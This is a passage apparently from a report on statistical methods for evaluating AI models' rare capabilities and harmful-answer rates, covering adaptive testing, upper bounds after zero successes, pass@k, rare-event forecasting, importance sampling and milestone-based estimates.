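The ability scale can also seem more precise than it is near the ceiling. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models had safety scores above 0.95, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. A score of 0.999 on 1,000 items means one unsafe response, so an estimate at the top of that range depends heavily on a single result and on the prior. Spagliardi and colleagues also warn that item difficulties and discriminations are specific to the models used for calibration.

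### An agent in production

A model's success rate on adaptively chosen items is a poor estimate of its success rate on the whole benchmark. If a pool's difficulties are spread evenly from −3 to 3, a model at θ = 2 would solve 78% of the pool and a model at θ = −1 would solve 35%. In an adaptive test, both would solve about half of their items.

*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) makes the same point about an agent that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of users a month. The paper estimates the agent's score on the full benchmark by keeping the results of the questions it attempted and filling in the predicted success probability for each of the others. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on the accuracy of the fitted model's predictions.

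One study used 574 runs of a 519-question benchmark, collected over 52 days as developers changed the agent. The first half was used for calibration and the second half for testing. With 200 questions, a Rasch-based adaptive test estimated the full-benchmark score with an average error of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.40 for a fixed subset spread over all levels of difficulty and 1.79 for random questions. With only 20 questions, the adaptive test was the worst, with an error of 9.8 points, compared with 5.5 for the fixed subset and 7.2 for random questions. The adaptive test picks questions of similar difficulty, and 20 of these are probably a poor basis for predicting the results on the other 499. An adaptive test that allowed for several distinct abilities was more accurate than both the Rasch version and random selection at every test length, with an error of 1.03 points at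 200 questions.

She and Lin deployed the fixed subsets anyway. Their system runs questions in parallel, and a full run already takes three hours. An adaptive test has to wait for each result before choosing the next question. Running the same questions every time also lets developers see which ones a change has affected.

They also tested a direct way of saving money on uniform items. If a question had produced the same result in every recent routine run, they reused that result instead of running the question again. This still required running 82% of the questions, and the estimated score was off by 0.81 points. Running a random 77% of the questions gave an error of only 0.69 points. The agent kept changing, which is probably why some of the reused results were no longer correct. The method still ranked the runs almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.997, but a threshold decision depends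 on the score. She and Lin leave decisions at thresholds to future work.

### Dynamic Boundary Evaluation

An adaptive test can only use items already in its pool. Wang and colleagues' Dynamic Boundary Evaluation generates new items when the pool runs out of them near a model's boundary, the region where the model succeeds about half the time. In the instruction-following category, an item combines a writing task with up to three constraints, such as a length limit, and a program checks whether the answer meets them. With 823 tasks and 83 types of constraint, there are far too many combinations to try them all.

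Wang and colleagues started with 500 random combinations and a panel of nine open models from four families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They planned 40 attempts per model on each item, or 180,000 in total, but stopped after 14 per model if each model had either passed every time or failed every time. A model with a 20% chance of success would fail 14 times in a row only 4.4% of the time. In this category, stopping early saved about a third of the attempts, mainly because the panel failed so many of the items.

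After 40 attempts, Wang and colleagues kept an item if at least one panel model had solved it between 20% and 80% of the time. This left 183 of the 500 items, which carried 92.5% of the full set's information about the nine panel models. The rule also discards items that some models always solve and others always fail. Wang and colleagues argue that the difficulty of such an item cannot be estimated, because an item has no information under their formula when every observed rate is exactly 0 or 1. But under the Rasch model, its difficulty would still fall between the abilities of the two groups. Steep items like this can be the most useful for a yes-or-no decision.

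They fitted the Rasch model to the 183 items, which put the panel models' abilities between −1.25 and +0.96. To check the scale, they refitted the Rasch model, leaving out each panel model in turn. The typical item moved by 0.12 units, and the panel models' estimated abilities moved by at most 0.05. A few items were much less stable, and at least one in each of the study's categories moved by more than 10 units.

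A new model first takes an adaptive test on these items. If its estimated ability is outside the panel's range, a search begins for items at its boundary. The search tries a combination of task and constraints, observes the model's success rate p on it, and computes a reward:

r = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|

The reward is 1 if the model succeeds half the time, 0.4 if it succeeds 20% or 80% of the time, and 0 if it always succeeds or always fails. Tasks and constraints with high rewards are more likely to be chosen in later rounds. The search shifts towards more constraints when an item is too easy and towards fewer when it is too hard. The target is 50 boundary items.

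To put the new items on the same scale as the old ones, Wang and colleagues have the nine panel models attempt each new item 40 times, then estimate its difficulty while holding the panel models' abilities fixed. They then re-estimate the new model's ability from the old and new items together.

When the search was run on the panel models, stronger models received harder items, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The fit was worst for the strongest model in this category, Qwen2.5-72B. The search looked for items that this model solved about half the time, but the scale predicted a success rate of only 35% on them.

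### A model above the panel's range

Wang and colleagues also tested five models from families absent from the panel. Four were within its range for instruction following, and their adaptive estimates differed from those based on all 183 items by 0.24 units on average. The fifth, Falcon-H1R-7B, was above the range:

| Items used | Estimated ability of Falcon-H1R-7B |
|---|---|
| Adaptive selection from the 183 | 1.28 |
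| All 183 | 1.38 |
| All 183 plus the new items | 1.76 |
| Adaptive selection plus the new items | 1.99 |

The search found 52 items, 3 of which were dropped because the panel's results were too uniform. The remaining 49 raised the estimate by 0.4 to 0.7 units. A threshold of 1.5 would have been above both earlier estimates and below both later ones.

The last two estimates are 0.23 apart, although their standard errors are only 0.028 and 0.037. These standard errors are calculated as if the item difficulties were known, so they leave out any calibration error. Without an independent measure of Falcon's ability, we cannot tell which estimate is closest to it. The search did produce items where the pool had few, but a result from one model slightly above the range is limited evidence that the search would work for a model far above it.

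### Aiming at the threshold instead

For a model far below a threshold, all these methods precisely measure ability at a level where no decision is needed. That measurement can still help show that the model is below the threshold, but only if the scale correctly predicts how the model would do on much harder items.

The four-step example shows how strong this assumption is. If the threshold is at θ = 2, the estimate of −0.69 is 3.8 standard errors below it, and a normal approximation gives the model less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being above the threshold. Yet the model has attempted only four items, none harder than 0. The rest of the confidence comes from the prior, which had already put the chance at about 2%, and from the assumption that one ability determines success on every item.

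That assumption may be wrong for a model with a specialised skill. The Rasch model predicts a 5% success rate on items at the threshold for a model at θ = −1. If the true rate were 20%, the model's ability on those items would correspond to θ = 0.6. An adaptive test centred on −1 would be unlikely to reveal this, because it would rarely, if ever, choose an item at the threshold. Forty attempts at threshold items would produce about eight successes instead of the predicted two.

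An evaluator can aim an adaptive test at the threshold with a small change, by choosing the items that give the most information there rather than at the current ability estimate. The stopping rule can also change. Balkır and colleagues stop testing two models once they are 95% confident which is better, and this took 32% fewer items than fixed-length adaptive tests. An evaluator could instead compare one model with the threshold and stop once the model is clearly on one side of it.

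The sequential probability ratio test, an older method for sorting test-takers into categories, works in a similar way. For a threshold at 2, an evaluator might compare an ability of 1.5 with one of 2.5, using Rasch items of difficulty 2. Each failure multiplies the odds of the lower ability by 1.65 and each success divides them by 1.65. Starting from even odds, failures have to outnumber successes by ten to make the lower ability 99 times as likely. If the evaluator applies the same limit in both directions, the test will take this many items on average:

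| True ability | Average number of items |
|---|---|
| −1 | 11 |
| 0 | 13 |
| 1.5 | 40 |
| 2 | 100 |

A model far below the threshold fails almost every item, so the test ends quickly. Tests run longer for models near the threshold, where more evidence is worth collecting. An evaluator who also wants to track progress between model generations can add a short adaptive test at the model's own level.

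### When no panel model has solved the item

Testing near the threshold requires items whose difficulty is known to be close to it. If every panel model fails an item on every attempt, the item's most likely difficulty is plus infinity, just as a model with no successes has an estimated ability of minus infinity. A prior makes the estimate finite, but Hofmann and colleagues point out that all items no calibration model solved receive effectively the same maximum difficulty. An adaptive test of a stronger model would quickly reach these items and could not rank them by difficulty.

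We can use the abilities of Wang and colleagues' nine panel models to see how little we learn from the failures. Given those abilities, we can use the Rasch model to calculate from an item's difficulty how likely it is that all 360 panel attempts fail, and how often a much stronger new model at θ = 7 would succeed.

| Item difficulty | Chance that all 360 panel attempts fail | Success rate of a model at θ = 7 |
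|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 88% |
| 7 | 66% | 50% |
| 9 | 94% | 12% |

The 360 failures are reasonable evidence against a difficulty of 5, but they barely distinguish 7 from 9. The new model would solve an item half the time at difficulty 7 but only one time in eight at difficulty 9.

Filtering removes these items, which hides the problem. Wang and colleagues keep an item only if at least one panel model solves it at least 20% of the time. The hardest items they keep are therefore only about 1.4 units above the strongest panel model, or around 2.3 on their scale, and the pool can't test a threshold beyond that. The search can generate harder items, but the same nine models have to calibrate them. If a new model were six units above the best panel model, about two-thirds of the items at the new model's boundary would go unsolved in all 360 panel attempts.

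Faulty items also make selection harder. Hofmann and colleagues found that 100-item MMLU tests contained an average of 0.01 mislabelled questions when items were chosen adaptively, compared with 0.75 when they were chosen at random. Adaptive selection picked fewer mislabelled items because they tend to have low discrimination. But discrimination can only be estimated if some models solve an item and others fail. If no model has solved it, a mislabelled item looks the same as an extremely hard one.

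Evaluators therefore need other evidence to estimate the difficulty of these items, such as the human completion times that METR uses. They can also build items from parts. If difficulty rises steadily as a task goes from one constraint to three, an evaluator could extrapolate to a task with six. But a computer attack with six steps may require an ability that no three-step attack does, so the extrapolation could be badly wrong.

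Once a stronger model solves some of these items, evaluators can add that model to the panel and calibrate the items properly. Hofmann and colleagues recommend updating the fitted model regularly with new results. This helps with later models, but evaluators have to judge the first model to reach the threshold before they can use its successes to calibrate the scale.

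## What zero successes in a limited number of attempts can hide

A model that fails an item on every attempt may still have some chance of solving it. After ten failures in a row, that chance could be as high as one in four.

### The upper bound

A model with success probability p fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a run of failures would have only a 5% chance:

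(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, the bound is then roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Attempts, all failed | Exact bound on p | 3/n | Chance that a model with p = 1% fails them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 38% | 92% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% | 90% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 5% |

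After ten failures, the chance that p is below 26% depends partly on how plausible each value of p was beforehand, so the bound alone doesn't show that this chance is 95%. If every value from 0 to 1 was equally plausible, the 95% limit would be 24%, which is close. If an expert had good reason to expect the model to succeed, the limit would be higher.

When every attempt fails, the lower bound on the success rate is always zero, which *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) calls trivial. Even if the failures don't rule out that a model can occasionally solve an item, they can never show that it can.

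The same formula applies to safety tests, which count harmful answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a test of 520 prompts with no harmful answers gives an upper bound of 0.57% on the rate of harmful answers. A model that gives one harmful answer in a thousand would pass such a test 59% of the time. Bringing this chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts.

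Developers usually make far fewer attempts at each hard item. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined how they report results with few or no successes. Anthropic made 30 attempts at each challenge in one evaluation, and a report on Google's Gemini describes 5 to 30, depending on the challenge's complexity. In the Gemini report, a challenge counted as solved after one success. If a model fails a challenge five times, its success probability could still be as high as 45%. After 30 failures, the upper limit is 9.5%. A reader who sees only "0% of challenges solved" can't tell which limit applies.

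### What breaks independence

The bound assumes that attempts are independent, meaning one failure doesn't make the next more likely. Suppose an item relies on a web service that is down in half of all test sessions, and the model succeeds 30% of the time when the service is up. Its overall success probability is 15%. Ten attempts in ten separate sessions would all fail 20% of the time, but ten in the same session would all fail 51% of the time. Ten attempts in one session are therefore about as informative as four independent ones.

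Attempts can also depend on each other if an agent finds files left over from an earlier attempt, or if the software returns a saved answer. Evaluators can prevent most of this dependence by starting each attempt in a fresh environment and spreading the attempts over several sessions.

Even when attempts are independent, the bound applies only to the set-up evaluators used. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports that DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding tasks, solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1 but only 20.4% at temperature 0 with the same harness. Failures at temperature 0 may therefore be weak evidence of how the same model would perform at a higher temperature.

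Wording can matter much more. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model write 25 rewordings of each of several hundred harmful requests. The rewordings were not meant to trick the model under test. For one request, the open model Qwen2.5-7B had an estimated 0.02% chance of giving a harmful answer with the original wording and a 45% chance with the most effective rewording. A thousand attempts with the original wording would most likely have produced no harmful answers. Similarly, a thousand failures on a capability item with one prompt may be weaker evidence of inability than a hundred failures spread over ten good prompts.

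### Pooling failures from several items

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of 20 items and never succeeds. Pooling the 200 failures gives an upper bound of 1.5% on the model's average success probability over the 20 items, even if some are harder than others. But that bound doesn't apply to each item separately. If the model has a 20% chance on one item and no chance on the other 19, its average is only 1%, and it would still fail all 200 attempts 11% of the time.

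How much the failures reveal depends on how the evaluator spreads the attempts. All three designs in the table use 200 attempts, and the model fails every one:

| Design | Bound on average p for these items | Bound on highest p among these items | Bound on average p for all items of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 items, 1 attempt each | 1.5% | 95% | 1.5% |
| 20 items, 10 attempts each | 1.5% | 26% | 14% |
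| 2 items, 100 attempts each | 1.5% | 3.0% | 78% |

The bound on the highest p depends only on the number of attempts per item. If each item gets ten attempts, an item with a p of 26% has only a 5% chance of showing no successes, regardless of how the model does on the other items.

The last column treats the items as a random sample from a larger population, such as all software flaws of a certain type. In the worst case, the model always solves some items in the population, but the sample contains none of them. If the model could solve 14% of the population, a random sample of 20 items would miss all the solvable ones 5% of the time. More attempts at the same 20 items wouldn't lower that chance.

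When a model has some successes, the same distinction affects the standard error of its score. If an evaluator makes n attempts at each of m items, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* gives the variance of the average score as:

variance = V/m + W/(m·n)

V is the variance of the true success probability p across items, and W is the average of p(1 − p). Adding attempts per item shrinks only the second term, while adding items shrinks both.

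The paper illustrates this with a simulation of 20 items, 20 attempts at each, and success probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 attempts as if they came from 400 separate items would have given 2.5 points, which is far too low. According to the formula, five times as many attempts at the same items would cut the standard error by only about 4%, while spreading the original 400 attempts over 100 items would cut it by almost half.

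These figures apply to estimating performance on the whole population of items and assume that the sample represents it. Evaluators often choose dangerous-capability items deliberately, so the last column of the table may not apply to those items. If one particular item represents the threshold, the evaluator needs more attempts at that item, because other items can't replace it.

The formula also fails when there are no successes, because V and W are then both estimated as zero, which gives a standard error of zero. The upper bounds in the table avoid this problem because they don't rely on the observed variance.

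### Tasks that a small coding agent never solved

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) gives an unusually detailed record of repeated failures by an agent built on Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model from Google. The tasks were software repairs with hidden tests, as in SWE-bench Verified. Nguyen had already checked that a known correct repair passed the tests and that an empty one failed.

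The original agent ran eight times on each of 128 tasks. It solved 10 every time, 35 some of the time and 83 never. Two modified versions of the agent then ran four times each on every task. Together they solved 7 of the 83 at least once, with 10 successes in 664 runs on those 83 tasks. The other 76 remained unsolved after 16 runs each, counting all three versions.

The successes prove that the underlying model can solve at least 7 of the 83 tasks with a slightly different agent. An evaluator who had dropped every task that the original agent failed eight times would have lost those tasks.

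The later successes don't prove that the original agent could have solved these tasks, since its success probability on them may have been zero until the modifications helped. They also don't prove that the modifications helped. Nguyen points out that an agent that solves a task one time in ten will fail it eight times in a row 43% of the time, so we should expect a few successes in later runs even if nothing changes. Settling the question would require running the original agent many more times on the seven tasks.

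The rule of three also doesn't give a valid bound for the original agent on the 83 tasks, because the agent's failures put those tasks in the group. It failed all 664 runs, so the rule would limit its average success rate there to 0.45%, but that limit doesn't account for regression to the mean. The modified agents succeeded in 1.5% of runs on the same tasks, more than three times the limit. A valid bound would need fresh runs of the original agent.

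No version solved 76 of the tasks, but 16 failures on a task are still consistent with a success probability as high as 17%, even if the three versions were equally able. Nguyen could complete about 250 runs an hour on one graphics card, so 300 runs on each of the 83 tasks would take about 100 hours and could lower the bound for a task to 1%. That is feasible for a small model with short tasks but would be very expensive for a frontier model that works on each task for hours.

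### The pass@k estimator

Suppose a model succeeds c times in n attempts at an item. The standard estimate of pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, is:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. With two successes in ten attempts and k = 5, 56 of the 252 possible choices contain no success, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

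With one of its harnesses, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt, but its estimated pass@5, the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts, was 52.9%.

If there are no successes, c is 0 and the two numbers in the fraction are equal, so the estimate is zero for every k. The usual estimate of its standard error is also zero. Both zeros arise only because no selection from ten failures can contain a success, but an evaluator could easily mistake them for strong evidence that retries wouldn't help.

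The estimator is still unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over many repeated evaluations. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving an item on each attempt and makes eight attempts. Its true pass@8 is 57%. The estimate is 0 in the 43% of evaluations without a success and 1 in the rest, so it averages 57%. But an evaluator who runs only one evaluation gets either 0 or 1, and neither is close to 57%.

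An upper bound is more useful. After n failures, the 95% upper bound on pass@k is:

1 − 0.05^(k/n)

After ten failures, the upper bound on the chance of at least one success is 26% for one further attempt, 78% for five and 95% for ten. So the evaluator can't rule out that a success is very likely in the next ten attempts. The evaluator would need 100 failures to bring the bound on pass@10 down to 26%.

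### Predicting results for more attempts

The pass@k estimator can't be used when k is larger than n, so predicting the result of 1,000 attempts from 16 requires further assumptions. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that even a very large number of items generally can't replace those assumptions.

The problem already arises with one attempt per item. If a model succeeds on half of the items, it may have a 50% chance on every item, or it may always solve half of them and never solve the rest. A second attempt would raise the share solved to 75% in the first case but leave it at 50% in the second. One attempt per item can't distinguish the two cases, even with a million items. Two attempts per item can, but they can't distinguish cases that differ only from the third attempt onwards.

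Singh and Singh examined how much this matters in practice, using public data with 10,000 attempts per problem by Meta's open Llama 3 models. They calculated what an evaluator could have concluded from 16 attempts at each of an unlimited number of similar problems. For the larger model on mathematics problems, the highest possible share still unsolved after 1,000 attempts was about 2,600 times the lowest. In another of the four cases, it was only 1.5 times the lowest. With 64 attempts per problem, the range for the mathematics problems shrank to about 3%.

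They also derive a range that needs only the share of items with no successes. If this share is u after n attempts, the share still unsolved after a larger number of attempts, k, lies between u^(k/n) and u. For example, if 60% of items are unsolved after 10 attempts, between 0.6% and 60% could be unsolved after 100. The low end applies if all the items have the same success probability, and the high end if the model will never solve the remaining ones. The full record of successes usually narrows the range, while sampling error in u widens it.

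Even 10,000 attempts leave some uncertainty. The larger Llama model never solved 87 of 140 competition programming problems. If its success probability on those 87 is exactly zero, 71.3% of all 140 problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. If an evaluator instead adds half a success to each problem's record, a common correction for small counts, the estimate is 67.8%.

### Sampling until the model succeeds

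An evaluator can check each answer as the model produces it and stop after r successes, instead of fixing the number of attempts in advance. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success probability is r/K. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced this method, called PassUntil, in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*.

Hu and colleagues wanted to know whether abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models had been growing unnoticed in smaller ones. They found success rates of around 1 in 100,000 in models that would score zero on an ordinary test, and these rates rose steadily with model size. They used the smaller models' results to predict how well a 2.4-billion-parameter model would write code, and the prediction was off by 0.05%.

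A model with success rate p needs an average of about 1/p attempts for each success, or 100,000 attempts when p is 1 in 100,000. Hu and colleagues usually stopped after one or two successes and set a limit of around 100,000 attempts. A model with a p of 1 in 100,000 would reach that limit without a success 37% of the time, and the evaluator would then have only the zero-success bound of 0.003%.

Stopping at the first success also makes the estimate unreliable. If p is 1% and K is the number of attempts, the average of 1/K over many repetitions is 4.7%, because an early success gives a very high value. Stopping at r successes, where r is at least two, and using (r − 1)/(K − 1) removes this bias, but the estimate remains imprecise unless r is much larger.

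PassUntil also needs a scorer that almost never accepts a wrong answer. Hu and colleagues restrict the method to tasks that can't be solved by random guessing, which excludes multiple-choice questions. Other scoring errors can also produce false successes. If a scorer wrongly accepts one failed attempt in 10,000, a model that can't solve the item would seem to have a success rate of 0.01%. Evaluators should therefore read a rare attempt marked correct before drawing conclusions from it.

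### Rare successes and the benefit of retries

Items with tiny success probabilities can strongly affect how much a suite's overall result improves with more attempts. On a single item with success probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows. Across a whole suite, however, the share of unsolved items often shrinks much more slowly, roughly in proportion to k^(−b) for some constant b (a power law).

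Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how both can be true. They studied small models attempting 128 mathematics problems and leading models given 159 prompts meant to elicit harmful answers. The average follows a power law if enough items have success probabilities close to zero. The model quickly solves the easier items, and later gains come from the ones it solves once in a hundred or once in a thousand attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law with exponent b requires the density of success probabilities near zero to be proportional to p^(b − 1).

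If the items' success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of items unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), or 9% after 10 attempts, 1% after 100 and 0.1% after 1,000.

This case also shows what an evaluator loses by dropping unsolved items. Suppose the model makes ten attempts at each item, and the evaluator removes the 9% it never solves in those attempts. If the model then made 1,000 fresh attempts at every item in the original suite, about 90% of the items it first solved between the 100th and the 1,000th attempt would be ones the evaluator had removed. Over those extra attempts, the share of items solved would therefore barely rise on the shortened suite but would rise noticeably on the full one.

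Some suites behave differently. Attackers eventually got a harmful answer from one Llama 3 model on every prompt. Too few of the prompts had a tiny success probability, so the share of failures fell faster than a power law. If a suite contains items that the model can never solve, the share of unsolved items will level off. An evaluator can't tell from a few attempts whether an unsolved item has a success probability of zero or 1 in 1,000.

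The number of unsolved items is still useful for forecasting. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a smooth distribution of success probabilities so that the share below the smallest measurable rate matches the share of items with no successes. On simulated data, this estimated the power law's exponent with about a tenth of the usual method's error. But the data were simulated to follow a power law, and the fitted curve's shape near zero is an assumption. Singh and Singh's result shows that other shapes could match the same counts and give very different forecasts.

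### Forecasting from the highest rates

A developer may test a model on 1,000 prompts, see no harmful answer, and then release it to users who send far more prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicts the highest chance of a harmful answer on any single one of those later prompts.

The method needs a probability for each test prompt rather than a single success or failure. Jones and colleagues mostly obtained it without sampling, by picking a specific harmful answer and calculating from the model's token probabilities how likely the model was to produce it. Even a very small probability is visible this way. They convert each probability p into a score:

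score = −log(−log p)

According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score often decreases linearly with that score when scores are high. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate the highest score among many more prompts.

They extrapolated by up to three orders of magnitude. In the main test, they used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates here because they make a model look safer than it is.

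These forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which won't hold if attackers adapt to the model. They also depend heavily on the ten highest scores, so an unlucky selection of test prompts can distort them. For capability items, a program or a computer attack can usually take many forms, so the probability of one particular solution can be far below the chance of solving the item. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test with sampled answers, and the forecasts remained accurate, but each of 10,000 prompts needed 100 to 500 samples, and the method still required some prompts with at least one harmful answer. If every attempt at every item fails, there are no highest rates to extrapolate from.

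### Sampling from an altered model

Angell and colleagues estimate small probabilities with fewer samples by using importance sampling. Instead of waiting for the original model to give a harmful answer, they alter its internal activations so that it does so more often. They then correct for the change by giving each harmful answer a weight:

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

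A harmful answer that is 100 times as likely under the altered model as under the original counts as one hundredth of a harmful answer. The average of these weights over all samples, with harmless answers counted as zero, estimates the original model's rate of harmful answers.

They first showed how much a single attempt can miss, using 313 harmful requests and five open models. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the least likely of the five to respond harmfully, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and some of the rare cases may be its mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000.

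Importance sampling matched the results of 10,000 ordinary samples using 10 to 20 times fewer. It could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time at that rate. The comparison left out requests for which none of the 10,000 ordinary samples was harmful. Some estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, and there is no independent check of their accuracy.

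The method requires access to the model's weights, which developers have for their own models but outside evaluators usually don't. It also requires an altered model that succeeds more often, but in ways the original could too. This is easier for harmful answers, because the model may already be able to give them and the alteration only has to make it less likely to refuse. To measure a rare ability, an evaluator would have to make the model better at the item, perhaps through fine-tuning or hints in the prompt, without leading it to solutions the original would almost never find.

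Long tasks make this harder because the weight of an attempt is the product of the weights of all its tokens, so over thousands of tokens a few attempts can dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues explain how to extend the method to multi-turn conversations, but they tested it only on single answers from models that don't reason before answering. For long agentic items, evaluators therefore still have to rely mainly on more attempts or on scoring intermediate steps.

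## Partial credit on tasks that are never completed

A model that fails a long task on every attempt may still complete most of the steps. The final outcome carries almost no Fisher information because it is nearly certain, but the outcomes of earlier steps may be uncertain. Evaluators can count the steps a model completes or combine the success rates of the steps to estimate its chance of finishing the task.

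### Multiplying the success rates of the steps

In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the milestone method for estimating small success probabilities. A milestone is an intermediate step of a long task that evaluators score separately. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, write the estimate as a product:

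P(task) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(last step, given all earlier steps)

To measure the second factor, the evaluator starts the agent as if it had already completed step 1. The starting point can come from a human-written solution to step 1 or from an earlier run in which the agent completed it.

Suppose a task has five steps and an agent passes each one 30% of the time. Its chance of completing the task is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. An evaluator who runs only the full task would need about 410 attempts on average to see one success, and would see none in 100 attempts 78% of the time. If the evaluator instead makes 100 attempts at each step and multiplies the five measured pass rates, the standard error of the product is about 35% of its value. Matching that precision with the full task would take about 3,400 attempts.

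Full attempts are inefficient here because fewer than 1% reach the fifth step, so most of the effort goes into measuring the first step. If the steps are equally long and every run stops at its first failure, the 3,400 full attempts take nearly ten times as much work as the 500 single steps.

If the agent never passes one of the steps, the product of the pass rates is zero, but the upper bound after zero successes still applies to that step. Suppose the agent passes each of the first four steps 30% of the time and fails the fifth in all ten attempts. The 95% upper bound is 26% for the fifth step and therefore about 0.2% for the whole task, treating the other four rates as known. An evaluator would need about 1,400 failed full attempts to reach the same bound. The bound is valid only if the agent can't finish the task without passing every step.

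### A test on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks that agents complete often enough for evaluators to measure the success rate directly. The tasks involved using a command line, running Python code, and solving logic and mathematics problems. Several came from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. In one task, a scavenger hunt, the agent opens a series of text files, each with a puzzle that leads to the next file. The agents used GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5.

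Højmark and colleagues chose tasks in which each step depends on the previous one, which should favour the method. They split each task into two to eight milestones, then made 100 full runs per task and 100 attempts per milestone. They graded the full runs under two rules. The strict rule required the agent to submit the correct value for every milestone in the right order, while the other required only a correct final answer.

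| Task | Success rate, every milestone required | Success rate, final answer only | Milestone estimate | Upper limit of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modifying a script | 1% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Debugging a program | 30% | 40% | 36.4% | 45.2% |
| Marathon pace | 20% | 25% | 17.6% | 23.2% |
| Collatz sequence | 72% | 76% | 66.6% | 75.3% |
| Secret Santa | 38% | 48% | 31.7% | 39.8% |
| Scavenger hunt | 46% | 79% | 39.2% | 47.7% |
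| Food sales | 73% | 95% | 76.9% | 84.4% |
| Fibonacci square | 27% | 29% | 24.8% | 32.8% |
| Freon volume | 58% | 91% | 55.6% | 64.9% |
| Repeated doubling | 96% | 96% | 95.2% | 96.6% |

The estimates agreed well with the strict success rates. Only one of the ten rates, for modifying a script, fell outside its interval. This may be because few agents passed the first step of that task, so the attempts at the second step all started from a handful of solutions, which may have been poor.

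When only the final answer counted, the measured rate was higher than the estimate on all ten tasks and above the upper limit on seven. For two of the seven, marathon pace and the Collatz sequence, the rate exceeded the limit by less than two percentage points, which could be chance because a rate measured from 100 runs has a standard error of about four points. But the gaps for the scavenger hunt, food sales and freon volume are far too large to be chance.

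Højmark and colleagues graded the same runs twice, so the difference between the two rates is the share of runs that reached the right answer without satisfying every milestone. In the scavenger hunt, 79 runs ended with the right answer, but only 46 of them had every milestone correct. The other 33 succeeded in a way that the milestone estimate leaves out.

The test provides little evidence about rare successes, which are the main reason to use the method. Only one task, modifying a script, had a success rate below 20%. The estimate for that task was about a tenth of the strict rate and a thirtieth of the final-answer rate, but one task can't show how large such errors usually are.

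### Routes that the milestones leave out

An agent can often finish a task by doing the steps in a different order, skipping one, or taking an unexpected approach. Højmark and colleagues give the example of debugging a large program, where it may not matter which fault the agent repairs first. They expect this to be a bigger problem as tasks become more complex.

Suppose the agent in the five-step example also has a 5% chance of finding a shortcut. Its true success rate is then about 5%, more than 20 times the milestone estimate of 0.24%. More attempts at each milestone would only narrow the interval around 0.24%, without correcting the error.

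For a dangerous capability, such an underestimate could lead a developer to rule out the capability and release a model that completes the task one time in 20. An overestimate would more likely lead to further testing or unnecessary safeguards.

For the same reason, *Choosing Before Acting* (2026), a study of agents that use tools, has GPT-4o judge whether each run satisfied the user's request instead of comparing the run with a single reference path. GPT-4o can accept equivalent tools or a different order, but its judgments may be unreliable on tasks that are too hard for it to solve.

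The milestone method can also overestimate an agent's ability, because a human-written starting point may be cleaner than anything the agent would have produced. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites ChainSWE, a benchmark in which agents repair a series of faults in the same software. The agents repaired 58.9% of the faults when each repair started from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes.

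Peng and colleagues recommend comparing the product of the step success rates with the success rate of full runs. If an agent makes each of four repairs 80% of the time, it should complete all four in 41% of runs. If it completes all four in only 10%, something about the full run is probably making the later repairs harder.

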